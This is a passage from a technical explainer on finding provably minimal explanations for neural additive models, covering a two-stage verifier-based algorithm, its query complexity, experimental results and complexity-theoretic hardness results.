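| Age | 2.5 | 0–3.6 | 1.8–3.6 | 1.8–2.7 | 2.25–2.7 |
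| Income | 2.0 | 0–2.8 | 1.4–2.8 | 1.4–2.1 | 1.75–2.1 |
| Credit history | 1.5 | 0–2.8 | 1.4–2.8 | 1.4–2.1 | 1.4–1.75 |
| Existing debt | 0.6 | 0–2.0 | 0–1.0 | 0.5–1.0 | 0.5–0.75 |
| Recent applications | 0.4 | 0–1.2 | 0–0.6 | 0.3–0.6 | 0.3–0.45 |

Age contributes 0.4 to the score, so the first query for age checks whether the age curve stays at or above 0.4 − 1.8 = −1.4. The curve falls below −1.4, so the drop is more than 1.8. After three queries per feature, 15 in all, no intervals overlap, although those for income and credit history touch at 1.75. The ranking is now certain, even though the program has estimated the age drop only to within 0.45.

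### Stage two: finding the cutoff

The program now lists the features from the largest drop to the smallest and looks for the shortest sufficient list that starts at the top:

1. Set low = 0 and high = n.
2. While low is less than high, let m be (low + high)/2, rounded down, and ask the verifier whether fixing the first m features is sufficient. If it is, set high = m. If not, set low = m + 1.
3. Return the first low features.

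For the loan applicant, the search starts with low = 0 and high = 5, so m = 2. Fixing age and income keeps the score at 0.5 or more, so high becomes 2. The next query has m = 1. With only age fixed, the score can fall to −1.5, so low becomes 2 and the search ends. The algorithm returns age and income after two queries to the whole model. Greedy deletion would have needed five queries and, in the order used earlier, returned three features.

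Binary search works here because adding features to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient. As the list grows, the answer to whether it is sufficient switches from "no" to "yes" only once. The proof in Bassan and colleagues' appendix shows that this is true for any ordering, although their main text suggests that the answer could switch several times if the list is unsorted. Sorting still matters because the shortest sufficient list from an unsorted ranking can contain unnecessary features.

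The steps above correct the printed pseudocode, which sorts features from smallest drop to largest but then fixes those at the start of the list. Even with a correct search, that order would give the loan applicant four features: recent applications, debt, credit history and income, the first of which is unnecessary. The printed search also tries a smaller set after finding one insufficient, returns the last set it tested even if it was insufficient, and never tests the empty set. The proofs describe the right procedure, and the small explanations in the experiments suggest that the researchers' program followed it. The ascending order would suit a simpler version in the same paper, which frees one feature at a time, starting with the smallest drop, and takes n queries.

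If the verifier times out in stage two, the program can treat the set as insufficient, much as greedy deletion does, but the explanation may then contain extra features. A timeout in stage one can leave two features unranked.

### Shortcuts

When the verifier finds that a curve falls below the midpoint, it often returns a counterexample, an input where this happens. Plain halving ignores the curve's value at that input, which is an upper bound on the minimum and may be much lower than the midpoint. Suppose the first query for age returns 43, where the age curve reaches its minimum of −2.1. The drop is then at least 2.5, so the interval becomes 2.5–3.6 instead of 1.8–3.6. Bassan and colleagues found that the counterexample was often at or near the true minimum. This is especially likely when the curve is flat at its lowest level, because any point on the flat stretch gives the exact minimum.

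The other end of the interval is still too high, and halving would lower it only gradually. The program can instead check whether the curve ever falls more than a small amount δ below the lowest value found so far. With δ = 0.01, a proof that the age curve never falls below −2.11 puts the drop between 2.5 and 2.51 after only two queries. The researchers suggest trying this when the verifier places the minimum in the upper half of the interval but cannot produce an input that reaches it. The upper bound is then probably close to the minimum.

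With these shortcuts, ranking the features often took only three queries per feature. Both shortcuts are safe because they only replace a valid bound with a tighter valid one.

For a NAM of the standard size, a program could find the minima exactly, apart from rounding error, without any halving. The lowest point within a range is always at a corner of the curve or at one end of the range, so the program would only have to check those points. When a network has one input, a layer of k ReLU units divides each straight piece of the curve into at most k + 1 pieces, so a network with layers of 64, 64 and 32 units has at most 65 × 65 × 33 = 139,425 pieces. The number of pieces can grow exponentially with the number of layers, however, so this method would not work for every deep network.

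### What "logarithmic" counts

For n features, stage two needs at most log₂(n + 1) queries, rounded up, because the minimum explanation can have any size from 0 to n and each query rules out about half of the remaining sizes. That is 5 queries for 23 features and 10 for 1,000.

Stage one is logarithmic in the precision it needs. Feature i takes about

log₂((βᵢ − αᵢ)/ξᵢ)

queries, where ξᵢ is the gap between feature i and its nearest neighbour in the ranking. If the starting interval has a width of 4 and the gap is 0.001, the program needs about 12 queries. A gap of 10⁻⁸, around the smallest in the experiments, takes about 29.

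The number of features does not appear in this formula, but the program has to repeat the work for every feature. With ρ processors, the time for stage one is proportional to

(n/ρ) · log₂(the largest value of (βᵢ − αᵢ)/ξᵢ)

The factor n/ρ disappears only if every feature has its own processor. In their abstract, Bassan and colleagues claim a logarithmic number of queries "after a parallelized preprocessing step". That preprocessing is stage one, so the claim covers only stage two. Their models had 20 to 30 features and they allowed up to 32 threads in their experiments, so each feature could have its own thread.

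The table shows the approximate totals for their three datasets, assuming three queries per feature in stage one.

| Dataset | Features | Greedy deletion: queries to the whole model | Stage one: queries to one-input networks | Stage two: queries to the whole model, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 30 | 30 | 90 | 5 |
| Loan repayment (CREDIT) | 20 | 20 | 60 | 5 |
| Home-equity loans (FICO HELOC) | 23 | 23 | 69 | 5 |

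The two-stage algorithm makes about three times as many queries as greedy deletion. It can still be faster because most of its queries are much smaller. A standard one-input network has 160 hidden units, while a whole NAM with 23 features has 3,680. The small queries can also run in parallel. In greedy deletion and in the binary search of stage two, each answer determines which set to test next, so the queries must run one after another. Extra processors therefore speed up stage one but barely affect stage two. On a single processor, the algorithm takes longer but still finds a minimum explanation.

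Adding features also makes stage one harder because it crowds the drops together. If n drops are scattered at random over a fixed range, the smallest gap is typically around 1/n² of that range. Doubling the number of features cuts the smallest gap to about a quarter, which adds two rounds of halving for the closest pair even if every feature has its own processor.

### Near-ties and the worst case

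The formula for stage one gives no upper limit on the number of queries, since two drops can be arbitrarily close. Bassan and colleagues derive a limit using the fact that a computer stores each weight with finitely many bits. For each pattern of ReLU units switched on and off, a one-input network is a straight line whose slope and height come from the weights. Its minimum is therefore a fraction, whose length in bits is at most proportional to that of the network's weights and biases. Two different fractions of limited length cannot be arbitrarily close. Each query adds about one bit of precision, so the number of queries needed to separate two different drops is at most proportional to the model's encoding size, the total number of bits in its weights and biases.

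This explains why *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* describes the same algorithm as needing a number of queries that is, in the worst case, linear in the encoding size. The encoding size is far larger than the number of features. A standard one-input network has 6,401 weights and biases, or about 205,000 bits if each takes 32 bits. A bound of that order is much better than an exponential one, but it doesn't guarantee a practical running time. In practice, the verifier's numerical tolerance would become a problem long before the algorithm made that many queries.

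Exact ties need a separate rule. They arise easily, since every curve that is flat around the current input has a drop of exactly zero. Bassan and colleagues include exact ties in their proof that the algorithm stops, but the loop as printed can keep halving the intervals around two equal drops forever. A program can avoid this by stopping once the intervals are narrower than any possible gap between different drops. Two features whose intervals still overlap must then be tied, and either can come first.

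A program could also stop much earlier and accept some uncertainty about the order. The explanation would still be sufficient, because stage two checks it. If the program puts two nearly tied features in the wrong order, the explanation can be larger than the minimum only if the total drop of the free features differs from the budget by no more than the tiny gap between those two features.

Many ties do not need resolving. For the loan applicant, debt and recent applications both end up free, so it makes no difference which has the larger drop. The algorithm in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, designed for models with interactions, uses this. After each round, it calculates the size of the smallest explanation twice, first assuming that every drop is at the top of its interval and then that every drop is at the bottom. If the two sizes agree, the explanation from the first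 calculation is a minimum explanation, and the algorithm can stop. In a NAM, each calculation only requires sorting the bounds and adding them up.

| Queries per feature | Size if drops are as large as possible | Size if drops are as small as possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |

For the loan applicant, the two sizes agree after three queries per feature. With age and income fixed, the remaining drops total at most 1.75 + 0.75 + 0.45 = 2.95, which is within the budget of 3.0. With only age fixed, the remaining drops total at least 3.95, which is over the budget. The method doesn't need to query the whole model. It still has difficulty when the total drop of the free features is very close to the budget, but that is a single comparison, whereas a full ranking has to separate every pair of neighbouring features.

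### Why some queries are unavoidable

Bassan and colleagues also prove a lower bound. Under the usual assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, any method for finding the size of a minimum explanation for a NAM needs at least on the order of log N queries to an NP oracle, where N is the encoding size. They show that a method using fewer queries would also give a way to solve MaxSAT with fewer. Given a list of conditions on yes-or-no variables, such as "A or not B", MaxSAT is the problem of finding how many can be true at once. Mark Krentel showed in 1986 that it requires a logarithmic number of queries.

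The proof first turns the list of conditions into a ReLU network that counts how many of them are true. It then reduces the network's inputs to one by storing the yes-or-no answers in the binary digits of a single number. With three variables, for example, the number 5 is 101 in binary and stands for yes, no, yes. An extra term ensures that the network never reaches its highest output between two valid combinations. The highest point of this one-input curve gives the answer to the MaxSAT problem.

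Finding that highest point is hard, and the last step of the proof builds a NAM for which the point can be worked out from the size of an explanation. For a list of m conditions, the NAM has an intercept of m² and m² features that all use the same curve turned upside down. If there are three conditions and every feature starts at a value where none of them is true, the nine features each contribute zero, so the score equals the intercept, 9.

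| Most conditions that can be true at once | Drop of each feature | Features that can be free | Size of a minimum explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 |

Each answer to the MaxSAT problem gives a different size, so the size determines the answer. All nine drops in this model are equal, so ranking the features is trivial, and the only hard part is finding the minimum of one curve.

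The lower and upper bounds are far apart. A standard NAM with 23 features has an encoding size of about 4.7 million bits, and the base-2 logarithm of that is about 22. Ignoring constant factors, the worst case could therefore require anywhere from 22 to 4.7 million queries.

### Several classes and numerical predictions

With more than two classes, the program can run both stages on the predicted class's lead over one rival at a time. For each feature, a network with about twice as many hidden units can compute the difference between the two classes' curves. A model with ten classes needs nine runs. Combining the features from all nine explanations guarantees that the prediction won't change to any rival, but a smaller set may also guarantee this, as in the earlier example with two rivals.

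For a numerical prediction, Bassan and colleagues run the same algorithm with the largest acceptable fall as the budget. Users will often want to limit changes in both directions, however, and that requires two budgets. Suppose a predicted house price must stay within 20,000 of its current value:

| Feature | Largest fall | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Location | 15,000 | 5,000 |
| Floor area | 5,000 | 15,000 |
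| Age of building | 12,000 | 12,000 |

Sorting by the largest fall picks location, and sorting by the largest rise picks floor area. Fixing both features keeps the price within the limits. But fixing only the building's age also works, since the other two features can then move the price by at most 20,000 in either direction.

*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* handles several budgets at once with a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints and a linear objective in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each feature has a variable that is 1 if the feature stays fixed and 0 if it is free, and a solver looks for the assignment with the fewest 1s that satisfies every budget. For a NAM with exact drops, this gives a true minimum explanation for a multiclass prediction or a two-sided limit. The solver may take exponential time in the worst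 case.

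## Measured size, speed and reliability of the explanations

In *Provably Explaining Neural Additive Models*, Bassan and colleagues tested the two-stage algorithm on three datasets. Breast Cancer has 569 tumours to classify as malignant or benign, CREDIT has 1,000 loans to classify by likely repayment, and FICO HELOC has 10,459 home-equity credit applications. They trained one NAM per dataset, with the usual 64-64-32 network for each feature. They averaged results over 50 inputs per dataset, with a time limit of 600 seconds, and left out trivial cases, such as predictions whose explanation contained every feature. Each feature could vary independently by up to ε on a normalised scale, with ε = 0.5 for CREDIT and FICO HELOC and 0.01 for Breast Cancer.

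### Size and time against greedy deletion

The baseline was greedy deletion, which guarantees only a subset-minimal explanation. It ran in lexicographic order, which takes the features as listed, and in sensitivity order, which tests the apparently least influential features first. Explanation sizes are average numbers of features.

| Method | Breast Cancer (30 features): size | Time (s) | CREDIT (20 features): size | Time (s) | FICO HELOC (23 features): size | Time (s) |
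|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage algorithm | 4.00 | 35.6 | 3.76 | 132.7 | 5.59 | 317.9 |
| Deletion, lexicographic | 16.58 | 634.9 | 12.42 | 473.6 | 15.60 | 146.2 |
| Deletion, sensitivity | 16.27 | 636.8 | 3.82 | 407.9 | 9.45 | 250.1 |

On Breast Cancer, the two-stage algorithm was about 18 times faster than deletion and gave explanations a quarter of the size. But deletion's average times exceed the 600-second limit, so most of its runs probably stopped with features still untested. Without the limit, deletion would have taken longer but returned fewer than 16 features, so the table probably understates the speed difference and overstates the size difference.

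On CREDIT, deleting features in sensitivity order gave explanations almost as small as the two-stage algorithm's but took three times as long. The average sizes differ by 0.06, or about three features in total across all the inputs. If the two-stage algorithm always found a minimum explanation, its explanation for a given input could not be larger than deletion's, so its average squared size could not be larger either. But the published means and standard deviations give an average squared size of 21.0 for the two-stage algorithm and 18.0 for deletion. Either the two averages cover different inputs, or some of the two-stage explanations were larger than the minimum, perhaps because of time-outs.

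On FICO HELOC, the two-stage algorithm was the slowest of the three methods, taking more than twice as long as lexicographic deletion, but its explanations were much smaller. Lexicographic deletion may have been fast because it freed so few features, which kept its queries easy. Bassan and colleagues write in their abstract that their approach "substantially reduces the computation time", but it did so on only two of the three datasets.

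The times are not comparable across datasets because the CREDIT experiments ran on a server with two data-centre graphics cards, and the others on a machine with a laptop processor. The baselines could also have been faster, since neither tests features in batches. In Wu and colleagues' experiments on image networks, batching and a better order together reduced the time by 45% to 90%. A similar reduction here would have narrowed the gap on Breast Cancer and CREDIT and widened it on FICO HELOC.

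Deletion also has the advantage that a user can stop it at any time and keep the current set, which is sufficient at every step. The two-stage algorithm can't return anything smaller than the full set until it has ranked the features. When Bassan and colleagues plotted explanation size against time, their two-stage algorithm started later but quickly overtook deletion after ranking the features.

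Fifty inputs are enough to establish a difference as large as 4 features against 16. At 95% confidence, the margin of error for the average size is about 1.2 features for Breast Cancer, 0.7 for CREDIT and 0.5 for FICO HELOC. But these margins apply only to inputs that passed the filter, and the paper does not report how many failed it, so a bank could not use the averages to predict the size of its next applicant's explanation. The margins also ignore differences between training runs, which can change a NAM's curves considerably. The experiments used at most 30 features, so they provide little evidence about models with hundreds, where a logarithmic number of queries should help more but near-ties should also be more common. The paper mentions a fourth model, for a numerical outcome, but reports no results for it.

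The accuracy of the CREDIT model is also surprisingly high. Bassan and colleagues report 94.9%, whereas *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* reports 72.5% on German Credit for a model that can also use pairs of features. German Credit has the same number of cases and features as CREDIT. If they are the same dataset, the higher figure may include training cases. Any proof about the model would still hold, but a model that has memorised its data may have unusually steep curves and extreme scores, which both affect the size of explanations.

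### Replacing the verifier with samples

Bassan and colleagues also tested whether sampling could replace the verifier. They ran the same algorithm but replaced each verifier query with an evaluation of 1,000 evenly spaced points. They then used α,β-CROWN to check whether the resulting explanations were sufficient.

| Dataset | Method | Size | Time (s) | Proved sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREDIT | Verifier | 3.76 | 132.7 | 100% |
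| CREDIT | Sampling | 2.67 | 5.1 | 31% |
| FICO HELOC | Verifier | 5.59 | 317.9 | 100% |
| FICO HELOC | Sampling | 3.04 | 6.9 | 25% |

Sampling was 26 times faster on CREDIT and 46 times faster on FICO HELOC, but most of its explanations failed the check. The exact percentages match 16 of 51 explanations passing on CREDIT and 13 of 51 on FICO HELOC. With so few cases, the true pass rates could plausibly be between 20% and 45% on CREDIT and between 16% and 39% on FICO HELOC.

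Some of the failures may be explanations that the verifier could neither prove nor refute in time, but the sizes suggest that many were insufficient. Sampled explanations had on average 1.1 fewer features than the verified ones on CREDIT and 2.5 fewer on FICO HELOC, and no set smaller than the minimum can be sufficient.

The five-feature loan model shows how a missed dip leads to an explanation that is too small. The age curve has a deep dip close to the applicant's age of 41, so age has the largest worst-case drop, 2.5. Suppose every sampled point misses the dip and the program estimates the drop as only 0.2:

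| Feature | True drop | Drop found by sampling | Running total of sampled drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Recent applications | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Existing debt | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Credit history | 1.5 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| Income | 2.0 | 2.0 | 4.7 |

The budget is 3.0, so the program frees the first four features and returns income alone. But the true drops of those four features total 5.0, so the score can fall from 3.0 to −2.0 and the bank might reject the application. The correct explanation was age and income. Sampling can underestimate a drop by missing a low point, but it never overestimates one, so its errors make explanations too small.

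Bassan and colleagues attribute the failures to peaks and dips between the sampled points, but this probably explains only some of them. With ε = 0.5, each feature's range is at most 1 wide, so 1,000 points are about 0.001 apart. A curve would need a slope of about 2,000 to fall by 1 and recover between neighbouring points.

The queries to the whole model are a more likely source of error. With three of CREDIT's 20 features fixed, trying just two values of each of the other 17 takes 131,072 points. A sample of 1,000 will rarely include a point where all the free features are near their worst values at once. The paper does not explain how the researchers arranged the points in these queries. A better sampling program would use additivity by finding the lowest sampled value of each curve separately and adding these values. This might fail much less often, though it would still prove nothing.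 The experiment therefore does not show how often a careful reader of a NAM's plots would be wrong.

### How far the features may vary

As ε increases, explanations get larger and take longer to find.

| ε | Breast Cancer: size | Time (s) | CREDIT: size | Time (s) | FICO HELOC: size | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 4.00 | 35.6 | – | – | – | – |
| 0.1 | 4.45 | 115.1 | 1.79 | 76.8 | 2.77 | 131.3 |
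| 0.2 | 6.29 | 143.8 | 2.80 | 97.2 | 3.88 | 136.8 |
| 0.5 | 9.76 | 146.0 | 3.76 | 132.7 | 5.59 | 317.9 |

The average of 4 features on Breast Cancer depends on an unusually small ε of 0.01. At the ε used for the other two datasets, the average is almost 10. Bassan and colleagues say they chose 0.01 to make the comparison with deletion interesting, and they give no deletion results for Breast Cancer at larger values of ε.

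The blank cells mark settings with too few non-trivial explanations to average. At ε = 0.01, most CREDIT and FICO HELOC predictions probably could not change, so no feature had to stay fixed. These inputs can have non-trivial explanations at a larger ε, so the averages in different rows may cover different inputs.

What ε means in practice also depends on how the features are scaled. If each feature runs from 0 to 1, ε = 0.5 allows a feature in the middle of its range to take any value. If one unit is a standard deviation, the same ε allows a change of only half a standard deviation. The paper says only that the inputs are normalised. An explanation given to an applicant would need to state the range in years or pounds.

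### Processors and near-ties

Additional processors shortened the ranking stage but barely affected the search for the cutoff, as expected from the algorithm's design. Bassan and colleagues add that even with one processor, their method improves both explanation size and computation time "by design". The design guarantees only the improvement in size, and on FICO HELOC the method was slower than deletion even with up to 32 threads.

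One experiment measured the effect of near-ties on ranking time. It used a model with two feature networks that were identical except for a small amount added to the final bias of one. The ranking ran without the shortcuts that use counterexamples.

| Shift in bias | Ranking time (s) | Increase over the row above (s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | – |
| 0.1 | 7.58 | 7.50 |
| 0.01 | 12.71 | 5.13 |
| 0.001 | 16.24 | 3.53 |
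| 0.0001 | 20.95 | 4.71 |
| 0.00001 | 28.37 | 7.42 |
| 0.000001 | 31.54 | 3.17 |
| 0.0000001 | 36.57 | 5.03 |

With a shift of 1, the starting intervals did not overlap and the ranking was almost immediate. Below 0.1, each tenfold reduction in the shift added about 5 seconds on average. Reducing an interval tenfold takes about 3.3 halvings, so each halving took roughly 1.5 seconds. The time therefore grows with the logarithm of the precision, as the theory predicts. At the same rate, resolving a gap of 10⁻⁸, about the smallest in the trained models, would take around 41 seconds. In those models, ranking time also depended on other factors, such as how the verifier handled each curve.

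The test changes the final bias, which normally moves the whole curve up or down and so changes its minimum but not its worst-case drop. The researchers therefore seem to have measured how long it takes to separate two minima, although the algorithm ranks features by their drops. The timings should still be a reasonable guide, because separating two drops uses the same halving procedure.

### Results on larger test sets

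*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*, from November 2026, is the closest thing to a replication. Three of its four authors also worked on the earlier paper, so it is not independent. It is mainly about models with interactions but includes ordinary NAMs for four other datasets. The researchers explained predictions for all 8,721 cases in the full test sets at ε = 0.1.

| Dataset | Features | Test cases | Mean size | Mean time (s) | Median time (s) |
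|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bike Sharing | 12 | 3,476 | 1.74 | 1.7 | 1.1 |
| California Housing | 8 | 4,128 | 1.22 | 5.8 | 1.8 |
| COMPAS | 13 | 1,056 | 3.69 | 3.9 | 1.1 |
| Heart Disease | 13 | 61 | 2.85 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

The explanations are again short, with averages close to the earlier ones at the same ε. The results cover the full test sets, so they are better evidence of what a typical user would see than averages over 50 selected inputs.

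The times fell from minutes to seconds, but these datasets have fewer features, and each job had its own graphics processor. More than half of the features in Bike Sharing, COMPAS and Heart Disease are categorical, so a program can try every value instead of calling a verifier. California Housing has only continuous features, and it had the longest average time despite having the fewest features. Its mean time is also three times its median, so a few difficult cases took much of the time. The paper gives no deletion times for these NAMs, so it is unclear whether the two-stage approach is usually faster.

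No independent team appears to have repeated either set of experiments. The later paper mentions an artifact that stores the output for every explained case, so anyone who has it can recompute the averages. The earlier paper doesn't link to any code, so outsiders cannot confirm that the program is free of the errors in the printed pseudocode.

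## Which explanations stay hard to compute for additive models

An additive structure makes minimum explanations much easier to find, but it does not help equally with every kind of explanation. In *Additive Models Explained*, Bassan and colleagues worked out how hard several kinds of explanation are to compute in the worst case for three types of curve: cubic splines (smooth curves made of cubic pieces), neural networks, and the boosted trees of an EBM. The difficulty also depends on whether the features have only a few possible values, such as the type of a loan, are whole numbers from a range too long to list, or are continuous.

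In the table, "many values" covers long ranges of whole numbers and continuous features, and "easy" means solvable in polynomial time. A smallest change is the fewest features that must change to reverse the prediction. A feature is redundant if changing it does not alter the predicted class of any input.

| Question | Few values, any curve | Many values, splines | Many values, neural networks | Many values, boosted trees |
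|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is this set sufficient? | Easy | Easy | coNP-complete | Easy (published as coNP-complete) |
| What is the minimum explanation? | Easy | Easy | coNP-hard | Easy (published as coNP-hard) |
| What is the smallest change? | Easy | Easy | NP-complete | Easy (published as NP-complete) |
| Is this feature redundant? | coNP-complete | Easy if continuous, otherwise coNP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |
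| What are the Shapley values of the score? | Easy | Easy | #P-complete | Easy (published as #P-complete) |
| What are the Shapley values of the label? | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Four of the published results for boosted trees overstate how hard explanations are to compute because of a proof error explained below. The type of input makes no comparable difference for ordinary neural networks, decision trees and tree ensembles.

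### Questions that depend on the lowest point of each curve

Checking sufficiency, finding minimum explanations and finding smallest changes are all easy once a program has computed each feature's worst-case drop. To find a smallest change, it frees the features with the largest drops first and stops when their total drop exceeds the score. The applicant in the five-feature loan model had a score of 3.0 and drops of 2.5 for age and 2.0 for income. No single feature can reverse the approval, but age and income together can. In the four-feature example, the score was also 3, but income had a drop of 4, so changing it alone was enough. The size of a change is the number of features involved, regardless of how far their values would have to move.

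If a feature has only a few values, a program can find the curve's minimum by evaluating it at each of them, whatever the curve's form. A cubic spline has infinitely many points, but each piece reaches its minimum either at one of its ends or where its slope is zero, which happens at no more than two points unless the piece is flat. A program can therefore find the minimum of a 20-piece spline by checking at most 61 points.

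Boosted trees should be easy too. A tree that uses one feature only compares it with fixed numbers, so its output is a series of flat steps. If the trees for a feature have 1,000 splits in total, their sum has at most 1,001 steps, and a program can check every one. The published hardness proof uses a single split to test whether a binary digit of the input is 1. For the digit worth 2, the split checks whether the input is at least 2. This test gives the wrong answer for 4, which is 100 in binary and so has a 0 in that place. A correct test for numbers from 0 to 7 needs splits at 2, 4 and 6, and the number of splits roughly doubles with each lower digit.

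### How a one-input network can be hard

Neural networks are different because depth lets a small network unpack one number into many yes-or-no answers. The lower-bound proof described earlier stores such answers in binary digits, which ReLU units can read one at a time. For a whole number x from 0 to 7, two units can compute

max(0, x − 3) − max(0, x − 4)

This is 1 if x is at least 4 and 0 otherwise, so it gives the first binary digit. The network subtracts 4 times that digit from x and reads the next digit from the remainder in the same way. For x = 5, the digits are 1, 0 and 1. Each additional digit needs only a few more units but doubles the number of combinations. If later layers check the digits against a list of conditions, finding the lowest point of the curve can mean searching all 2ⁿ combinations of n digits.

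This method fails for continuous inputs. At x = 3.5, for example, the first digit is one half, which is neither yes nor no. No ReLU network can extract plain binary digits correctly everywhere, because its output cannot jump from 0 to 1. The proof in *Additive Models Explained* does not account for this, but its conclusion is right. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (Bournez, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) solves the problem by writing the answers in base 4, with 1 for yes and 3 for no. Numbers starting with 1 lie between 0.25 and 0.5, and numbers starting with 3 lie between 0.75 and 1, so the extracted digit can change gradually between 0.5 and 0.75.

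For example, the sequence yes, no, yes becomes 0.131 in base 4, which is 29/64. Multiplying by 4 and subtracting the first digit leaves 0.31 in base 4, and repeating this twice more leaves zero. An input that is not a valid code normally leaves a positive remainder, which the network adds to its output as a penalty. Some invalid inputs also leave zero, but they all lie very close to a shorter code, and an extra stage of the network handles them.

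The finished network has a minimum of 0 if some combination of answers meets every condition, and at least 1/2 otherwise. Bournez and colleagues prove that telling these cases apart is NP-complete even with only four units in each hidden layer. Accepting an approximate answer does not remove the difficulty, because a rough estimate of the minimum would be enough to tell the cases apart. The problem is easy with one unit per layer and still open with two or three.

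Explanations for additive models are hard to compute only when the single-input networks have more than one hidden layer. With one hidden layer, a program can simply list the straight pieces of each network's curve. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that verification is already coNP-hard with one hidden layer if the network has many inputs.

### Why trained curves are usually manageable

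The number of straight pieces can grow exponentially with depth. The function

2 · max(0, x) − 4 · max(0, x − 1/2)

rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output through the same function again gives two peaks, and ten rounds give 512 peaks with only 20 units. But this pattern depends on precise weights. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a similar network, and most of the pieces disappeared.

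They also proved that when the weights are random, as they are at the start of training, the average number of pieces along a line is proportional to the number of units, whatever the depth. Each unit typically switches on or off only a few times along the line, so it adds few corners. In their experiments, networks trained to recognise handwritten digits started with about one piece per unit. The number fell slightly early in training, then rose, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value over 20 passes through the data.

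By this estimate, a standard NAM network with 160 units would have a few hundred pieces at most, far below its theoretical limit of 139,425. The estimate is less certain for NAMs than for the networks Hanin and Rolnick tested, which had 784 inputs. ExU units may also produce more pieces than estimated, because the theory assumes moderate slopes and theirs start very steep.

A developer doesn't have to rely on the estimate, because a program can count the pieces of each trained curve exactly:

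1. Start with the range of values the feature may take. Every unit in the first layer receives a straight-line function of the input, so it switches on or off at most once. Cut the range at those points.
2. Within each piece, every unit in the next layer also receives a straight-line function. Cut the piece wherever one of these units switches.
3. Repeat for the remaining layers, then evaluate the curve at every cut and at both ends of the range. The lowest value is the minimum.

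A curve with too many pieces to list may still be manageable if the input has limited precision. A 32-bit number has about 4.3 billion possible values. Evaluating a standard NAM network at all of them takes roughly 55 trillion arithmetic operations, which a modern graphics processor can do in minutes. NP-hardness concerns how the work grows as networks get deeper and inputs get more digits, and NAMs in current use have few layers and inputs with few digits.

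*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy* (2026) proves that for some networks with many inputs and one hidden layer, exact verification remains hard on average even after adding random noise to every weight and bias. The proof assumes that some problems in NP have no fast randomised solution.

### What additivity changes in the worst case

For continuous features, finding a minimum explanation is the only problem that falls into a lower complexity class for NAMs than for ordinary networks. A NAM with one feature is a neural network, so any question that is hard for a network with one input is also hard for NAMs. Finding a minimum explanation is Σ₂ᴾ-complete for ordinary networks, but sorting puts the problem for NAMs in Δ₂ᴾ, the class of problems solvable in polynomial time with an NP oracle. Most researchers believe this class is smaller than Σ₂ᴾ.

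A NAM's advantage over an ordinary network is much wider when each feature takes only a few values. Checking sufficiency, finding minimum explanations and smallest changes, and computing Shapley values of the score are then easy for a NAM but remain hard for an ordinary network.

For continuous features, NAMs have a larger practical advantage than these worst-case classes suggest. A program can list the pieces of a typical trained NAM curve, which makes the same four tasks easy. This isn't possible for an ordinary network with dozens of inputs, because the number of pieces grows much faster. Adding interactions between features to a NAM would make the tasks somewhat harder again.

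### Redundant features are easier to detect when inputs are continuous

Testing whether a feature is redundant is unusual in that continuous inputs can make it easier. Suppose a model approves an application when the points from four features total at least 12. One feature is worth 0 or 1 point, and the others are worth 0 or 3, 0 or 5, and 0 or 9. The one-point feature matters only if the others can total exactly 11. Their possible totals are 0, 3, 5, 8, 9, 12, 14 and 17, so the one-point feature is redundant, even though it always affects the score. If approval required 13 points, that feature would matter, because the others can total 12.

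With many features, deciding whether some combination gives a particular total is the subset sum problem, which is NP-hard. If the other features could instead take any value between their extremes, their total could be any number from 0 to 17, including those just below the threshold, so the one-point feature would matter.

The same reasoning applies to any additive model with continuous features and continuous curves, provided the model does not always predict the same class. A feature is redundant exactly when its curve is flat. Bassan and colleagues say the curve must be zero everywhere, but any constant will do, because it shifts the score by the same amount for every input. For a spline, a program can check whether the curve's highest and lowest points are equal. For a neural network, proving that a curve is flat can be as hard as finding its minimum. The problem also stays hard for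 boosted trees, because their jumps can make a continuous feature behave like a yes-or-no one.

### Shapley values of labels require counting

Computing Shapley values of the score requires only the average of each curve. Computing that average exactly over all possible inputs can be #P-hard for a deep one-input network, but developers usually average over the training data, which takes one pass. A program that has listed the straight pieces of a curve can also compute the curve's exact average over a range.

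Shapley values are harder to compute for labels than for scores because a label depends on whether the score reaches a threshold. In both cases, the Shapley values add up to the output minus the average output. For a label coded as 0 or 1, that average is the share of all inputs in class 1, so a fast way to compute the Shapley values would also give a fast way to count the combinations of feature values that reach the threshold. This counting problem is #P-complete even for a linear model with yes-or-no features, and 30 such features have more than a billion combinations. The same difficulty arises in calculating how often a prediction would stay the same if some features were fixed and the others varied at random.

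### Coarser inputs and contributions

Bassan and colleagues suggest two ways to make hard explanations easier to compute. One is to discretise the inputs, for instance by dividing age into five-year bands. Each curve then becomes a short table, and the work needed to find a minimum explanation or a smallest change grows only in proportion to the size of the model. Many additive models already discretise their inputs.

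The guarantee covers only the discretised model. If a bank makes decisions with the original curves and uses bands only to compute explanations, the explanations can miss a dip inside a band, just as they can with sampling. For the guarantee to cover its decisions, the bank would have to use the bands to make them too, which may reduce accuracy and can make the score jump after a small change in age.

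The other remedy is to use coarser numbers in the model, which helps with Shapley values of labels when each feature has only a few values. If the contributions are whole numbers, many combinations have the same total, so a program can count them together. Suppose three features contribute 0 or 1, 0 or 1, and 0 or 2. The program adds one feature at a time and records how many combinations give each total:

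| Features included | Total 0 | Total 1 | Total 2 | Total 3 | Total 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | – | – | – |
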